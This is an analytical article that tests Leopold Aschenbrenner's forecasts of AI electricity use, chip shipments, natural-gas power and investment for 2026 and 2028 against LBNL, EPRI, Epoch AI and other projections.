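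According to Ostrovsky, data center power requirements have roughly doubled each year, which would bring capacity to 60 GW by December 2026. A second estimate gives 54 GW. It assumes that the installed base grew from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents while computing per watt improved by the usual 40%, so 2.5 times the computing power needed about 1.8 times the electricity. Either figure implies an average capacity of about 42 GW over the year.

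At full load all year, 42 GW would use 368 TWh, equal to 8.4% of US production. Actual use depends on the chips' average load. World AI use would be about 295 TWh (6.7% of US production) at 80% load and about 185 TWh (4.2%) at half load. The US estimate of 145 TWh would then be between half and four fifths of the world total, which fits Ostrovsky's description of the US portion as "a large share".

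Aschenbrenner's 5% falls inside this range, but he counted only the chips shipped during the year. The capacity added in 2026 was 24 to 30 GW, compared with the 24 GW his table implies. At 50% to 80% of full load, those new chips would draw 12 to 24 GW over a full year, or about 2.5% to 5% of US production. His forecast was somewhat high for the new chips alone, but about right for what AI worldwide would use in 2026.

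### Why AI chips use less than their rated power

Aschenbrenner assumed that each H100-equivalent would draw 1 kW on average. Epoch AI's capacity figure implies about 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, and the 2026 average is closer to 1.3 kW because newer chips are more efficient. At 1.3 kW, the average draw would be almost exactly what he assumed if chips ran at 80% of full load, but only about 0.65 kW at half load. Whether his assumption was too high therefore depends mostly on utilization.

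LBNL's assumptions point to the lower figure. Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilization for training but less than 20% for inference in 2026, rising to 20% by 2030. Companies install enough inference servers for the busiest hours, so many sit idle at other times. In the model, an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Training accounted for about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024, and that share is falling. With training at around 30% in 2026, the formula gives an average draw of about half the rated power, even if a busy server draws its full rated power.

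In LBNL's model, the average server with eight GPUs draws just over 4 kW in 2026, or about 0.5 kW per GPU, excluding cooling. Nvidia's specifications list a maximum of 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kW per GPU. Much of the difference comes from low utilization, and some comes from older and less powerful GPUs.

The evidence for such low utilization is weak. LBNL's previous report assumed 40% for inference, and Smith and colleagues lowered it after several industry experts told them the real figure was probably much lower. They found no measurements that could show which figure was right. The 20% idle draw has better support, from tests at Brookhaven National Laboratory, but some experts suspected that idle power could reach 50% in data centers that keep servers ready to answer quickly.

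Demand has also changed since LBNL gathered this feedback in 2025. AI agents can work through the night, unlike people using chatbots, and companies have a strong reason to keep chips running while they are scarce. Smith and colleagues cite Google's statement that even its eight-year-old TPUs have "100% utilization" as evidence of long service lives, but it may mean only that customers had reserved every chip. Even so, inference utilization in 2026 was probably above LBNL's assumption, which would put world AI load nearer the middle of the 4–7% range than the bottom.

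### Contracts are not consumption

In mid-2025, the forecast would have appeared on schedule if power that AI companies had arranged to buy was counted along with what they already used. A yearly doubling implies that AI would use 2.5% to 3% of US electricity in 2025. Contracts and projects under construction came to about 7 to 9 GW. Adding them to AI's existing load gave 11 to 14 GW, or 2.3% to 2.9% of average US demand.

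That calculation counts future supply as present use. Some of the contracts were for plants that would not deliver power for years. Others covered nuclear plants already running, so signing those contracts added nothing to AI's consumption. The calculation also counts mostly American projects, while the column covers AI worldwide.

Its answer was nevertheless close. LBNL's figures imply that AI in the United States used about 90 TWh in 2025, or 2.1% of US consumption. If world AI capacity doubled to 30 GW during that year, it averaged about 22 GW. Running at 50% to 80% of full load, that capacity would have used electricity equal to 2.2% to 3.5% of US production. Aschenbrenner's power column was thus roughly on track in 2025, although the contracts could not have shown this.

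## Could AI still reach 20% of US electricity in 2028?

AI computing inside the United States will almost certainly not use 20% of the country's electricity in 2028. A range of 6% to 12% looks more realistic. Aschenbrenner's column compares the electricity used by AI computing worldwide with US production. That figure could still reach 20%, but only if shipments keep growing quickly and the chips run near full load. His forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents is the part of the 2028 row most likely to come true.

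If US electricity production grows 2% a year from 2026, it will reach about 4,570 TWh in 2028, and 20% of that is a little over 900 TWh. That is three times what LBNL's model implies for all US data centers in 2026, and six times the estimate of 145 TWh for US AI computing that year. To reach 20%, US AI electricity use would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 1.6-fold a year between 2024 and 2026.

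### Projections for US data centers

In a December 2024 report, LBNL projected that data centers would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity in 2028. Smith and colleagues now project 464 TWh for that year, near the middle of LBNL's range.

EPRI's range for 2030 depends on how many planned data centers companies finish. According to Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, the low scenario includes most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario includes all projects in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning.

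Two research firms have also published forecasts for 2030 and 2035. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) models a baseline and a case with faster growth. BloombergNEF's July 2026 forecast, reported in TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026), reaches 20%, but only in 2035, seven years after Aschenbrenner's date.

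The steepest forecasts date from early 2025. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper for the think tank CSIS, McGeady, Majkut and colleagues expected US AI data centers to grow from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW by 2030. They also cited a forecast from the research organization RAND that AI data centers worldwide would need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030.

| Forecast | Year | Measure | Projection | Total used |
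|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL's 2024 report | 2028 | US data center share | 6.7–12% | US electricity use |
| Smith and colleagues | 2028 | US data center share | 464 TWh, or about 9–10% | 4,480–4,980 TWh (calculated) |
| Smith and colleagues | 2030 | US data center share | 649 TWh, or 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) | ~5,500 TWh |
| Wilson and colleagues (EPRI) | 2030 | US data center share | 9–17% | ~4,300–4,700 TWh (implied) |
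| Carter and colleagues | 2030 | US data center share | 10% or 14% | US generation |
| Carter and colleagues | 2035 | US data center share | 12% or 18% | US generation |
| BloombergNEF | 2030 | US data center share | 12% | US electricity supply |
| BloombergNEF | 2035 | US data center share | 20% | US electricity supply |
| McGeady and colleagues | 2030 | US AI power capacity | 84 GW | None |
| RAND | 2027 | World AI power capacity | 68 GW | None |
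| RAND | 2030 | World AI power capacity | 327 GW | None |

These percentages are shares of different totals. For 2030, Smith and colleagues use a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. In that forecast, US electricity use grows about 5% a year to roughly 5,500 TWh, and demand outside data centers rises 24% between 2024 and 2030. In EIA's short-term forecast, total use grows only about 2% a year. If that pace continued, the total would be about 4,660 TWh in 2030, and the same 649 TWh would be 14% of it. But data centers alone would then account for nearly all the growth after 2026, so the share is more likely to be between 12% and 14%.

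EPRI's percentages seem to assume a smaller total for US electricity use than LBNL's. Smith and colleagues put EPRI's range at roughly 390 to 800 TWh, which implies total US use of 4,300 to 4,700 TWh. This is why EPRI's upper limit is a larger share than LBNL's (17% versus 15.3%), even though LBNL's upper limit of 843 TWh is more electricity.

LBNL reaches 843 TWh for 2030 only by setting every uncertain assumption to its high value. The most important assumption is how heavily inference servers are used and how much power they draw when idle. Setting that alone to its high value raises the projection from 649 to 782 TWh. Even 843 TWh is less than AI would need to reach 20% of US electricity in 2028, although it is a projection for two years later and includes non-AI computing in data centers.

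The forecasts from early 2025 are the strongest evidence for faster growth. At full load all year, the 84 GW in the CSIS forecast would use 736 TWh, or 13% to 16% of US electricity in 2030. RAND's forecast has held up well so far. World AI capacity was about 30 GW at the end of 2025 and is probably 54 to 60 GW now. If it kept doubling each year, it would pass RAND's figure of 68 GW in early 2027. A constant growth rate between RAND's two figures gives about 115 GW worldwide in 2028, which at full load would use electricity equal to 22% of US production.

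### How much power would the chips need?

Shipments of about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 need to grow only 1.83-fold a year to reach 100 million in 2028. They would reach 120 million if they doubled each year, and 188 million at the 2.5-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The forecast fails if growth slows too much or the 2026 estimate is much too high. For example, if shipments are 22 million in 2026 and double each year, they reach 88 million in 2028.

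Weak demand is unlikely to cause a shortfall. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in May that American AI companies could not get enough chips. The greater risk is that manufacturers cannot produce enough wafers and memory.

The power these chips need depends on their generation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates power per chip including servers, networking and storage but not cooling. Multiplying by 1.14, LBNL's approximate ratio for cooling and power losses at AI sites, gives the power a whole facility needs at full load:

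| Nvidia chip | Power per chip before cooling | H100-equivalents per chip | Facility power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 W | 1.0 | 1.66 kW |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 0.94 kW |
| GB300 (later Blackwell) | ~2,216 W | 2.53 | 1.00 kW |

*Facility power calculated from Epoch AI's and LBNL's figures.*

Blackwell chips therefore need almost exactly the 1 kW that Aschenbrenner assumed.

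If all 100 million H100-equivalents shipped in 2028 were GB200s, that would be 39.5 million chips, drawing 83 GW, or 94 GW with cooling. Running at full load all year, they would use about 825 TWh, or 18% of US electricity production. At 50% to 80% of full load, they would use 9% to 14%.

But most chips shipped in 2028 will be newer and more efficient. If computing per watt improves by the usual 40% a year for two more years, the same 100 million H100-equivalents would need only 48 GW. At 50% to 80% of full load, they would use 5% to 7% of US electricity production. If both forecasts count only the chips shipped in 2028, Aschenbrenner can therefore be right about shipments and wrong about electricity.

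Counting the chips already in service changes the answer. The following projection starts with 57 GW of world capacity at the end of 2026 and 0.95 kW for each H100-equivalent shipped that year, then applies the same 40% improvement:

| | Shipments double each year | Shipments grow 2.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents shipped in 2027 | 60 million | 75 million |
| H100-equivalents shipped in 2028 | 120 million | 188 million |
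| When shipments over 12 months pass 100 million | September 2028 | April 2028 |
| World AI power capacity at the end of 2028 | ~156 GW | ~199 GW |
| World AI electricity use in 2028, at 50–80% of full load | 555–890 TWh | 670–1,075 TWh |
| World AI load against US production | 12–19% | 15–24% |
| Average load needed to reach 20% | 82% | 68% |

*Projection calculated from Epoch AI's shipment and efficiency estimates.*

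A yearly doubling would reach 20% only if chips ran at a higher load than they probably do. Growth of 2.5-fold a year could reach it at a more plausible load. Installation delays make both harder, since a three-month gap between delivery and operation would lower the year's electricity use by 11% to 14%. Slower efficiency gains would raise electricity use, but not by much. Computing per watt of facility power rose by about a third a year between the H100 and the GB200, and using that rate instead of 40% raises the totals by about 5%.

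The best guess is that world AI load in 2028 as a whole will equal a percentage of US electricity in the mid-teens. The load could still reach 20% or more by December, even if the average for the year is below that.

### How much of that load would be in the United States?

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. If electricity use follows the same split, US AI computing would use 400 to 775 TWh in 2028 at the two growth rates, or 9% to 17% of US electricity.

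Under LBNL's model, AI would use about 280 TWh, or 6% of US electricity, if it keeps its current share of the growth in data center electricity. The gap between this and 20% comes partly from LBNL's low estimate of how busy inference servers are, and the rest comes from slower growth in shipments. Smith and colleagues rely on IDC's forecast of 19 million accelerators in 2030. If each drew as much power as a GB300, they would add 48 GW at full load. Under a yearly doubling, the United States would already be adding about 42 GW in 2028.

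The top of the 6–12% range assumes that shipments double each year and that chips average 65% of full load. Faster growth would raise the calculated figure, but American data centers would probably run short of electricity before reaching it.

### Could natural gas supply 100 GW?

Aschenbrenner proposed natural gas as the solution to the power constraint. In *Situational Awareness*, he argued that 40 rigs could drill enough wells for a 100 GW cluster in less than a year. He estimated that the power plants would cost about $100 billion, or under $1,000 per kilowatt. He thought combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's waste heat to generate more electricity, could be built in about two years.

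Aschenbrenner's argument about fuel is sound. His 1,200 wells would supply only about 83 GW by his own figures for gas output and plant efficiency, but the same rigs could drill the additional wells needed in two more months. McGeady and colleagues also considered fuel supply a "nonissue".

The main obstacle is the supply of gas turbines. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that getting enough of them "wouldn't be trivial", but he underestimated the wait. McGeady and colleagues reported in March 2025 that manufacturers' order books were full past 2028, so a project ordering then was unlikely to start before 2030. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his predictions on a personal website, puts the wait for the largest turbines at up to six years. It also counts more than 250 GW of gas plants in development in the United States, but any without a turbine already on order will almost certainly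 not be running in 2028.

American developers have built gas plants quickly before, adding more than 220 GW from 2001 to 2005, or 44 GW a year. Repeating that pace now would require manufacturers to expand their factories first.

Cost matters much less. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts only 78% of a gas plant's rated capacity as dependable, partly because winter storms can interrupt fuel supplies. By that standard, 100 GW of dependable power requires 128 GW of plants, which would cost $128 billion at $1,000 per kilowatt. Even at twice that price, the plants would cost about an eighth of the $2 trillion that Aschenbrenner expected the world to invest in AI in 2028.

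Grid connections are another limit. According to McGeady and colleagues, new data centers in Northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven years. To reach 20%, AI in the United States would need to use about 755 TWh more in 2028 than in 2026, equivalent to an extra average load of 86 GW. Data centers typically use around half of their connection capacity, so this would require about 172 GW of new connections in two years. In LBNL's projection, connection capacity grows by 17.4 GW a year.

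Existing power plants could provide some of the electricity by running more often. Carter and colleagues found that existing coal and gas plants would meet 55% to 85% of the additional demand in their faster-growth case, because so little extra capacity can come online by 2030. US coal plants ran at 42% of capacity in 2023, compared with 61% in 2014. Returning to the 2014 rate would produce about 310 TWh more a year, or two fifths of the 755 TWh. However, most of these plants are at least 40 years old, and they have little spare capacity when demand peaks.

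Some companies avoid the grid by generating power at the data center. Marshall cites an estimate from the research firm Cleanview that a third of planned data centers would do this, and reports that most of that generation would use gas. Meta has ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion site in Louisiana. These projects avoid the wait for a grid connection but still need turbines. Smaller generators can arrive sooner, and xAI rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis data center, at a much higher cost per unit of electricity.

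Power shortages are already delaying construction. Marshall also cites an estimate by Sightline Climate that about a third of the data centers due to open in 2026 could open late or not at all, partly because of limited power and grid equipment. Aschenbrenner was right that the industry would turn to gas, but gas cannot supply another 100 GW by 2028. AI's power demand worldwide depends less on American turbines than US demand does, because companies can install chips in other countries.

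### Can the world invest $2 trillion in a year?

Investment is projected to be $530 billion to $625 billion in 2026 and would have to grow 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year from there to reach $2 trillion in 2028. At the recent pace of about 1.7-fold a year, it would reach $1.5 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a higher starting point, with spending approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, or about 3% of US GDP.

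Two trillion dollars would be around 6% of US GDP, although other countries would pay for part of it. Aschenbrenner's closest precedent was the British railway boom of the 1840s, when private railway investment over a decade totaled about 40% of one year's GDP, or an average of about 4% a year.

The largest cloud companies can no longer finance this growth from cash flow alone, so it depends on borrowing and on AI revenue, which is growing very quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. But if equipment lasts five years, companies would need to earn $400 billion a year to recover a single year's investment of $2 trillion, on top of the cost of electricity and staff. Epoch AI thinks that more than doubling annual spending from about $1 trillion in 2027 would be feasible only if AI dramatically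 accelerated economic growth.

The world could ship 100 million H100-equivalents for less than $2 trillion. Dividing the investment projected for 2026 by shipments of about 30 million gives roughly $17,700 to $20,800 per H100-equivalent. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, that falls to between $8,000 and $9,400 in 2028, and 100 million would cost less than $1 trillion. Expensive memory could raise the total, but it would have to more than double the cost to reach $2 trillion.
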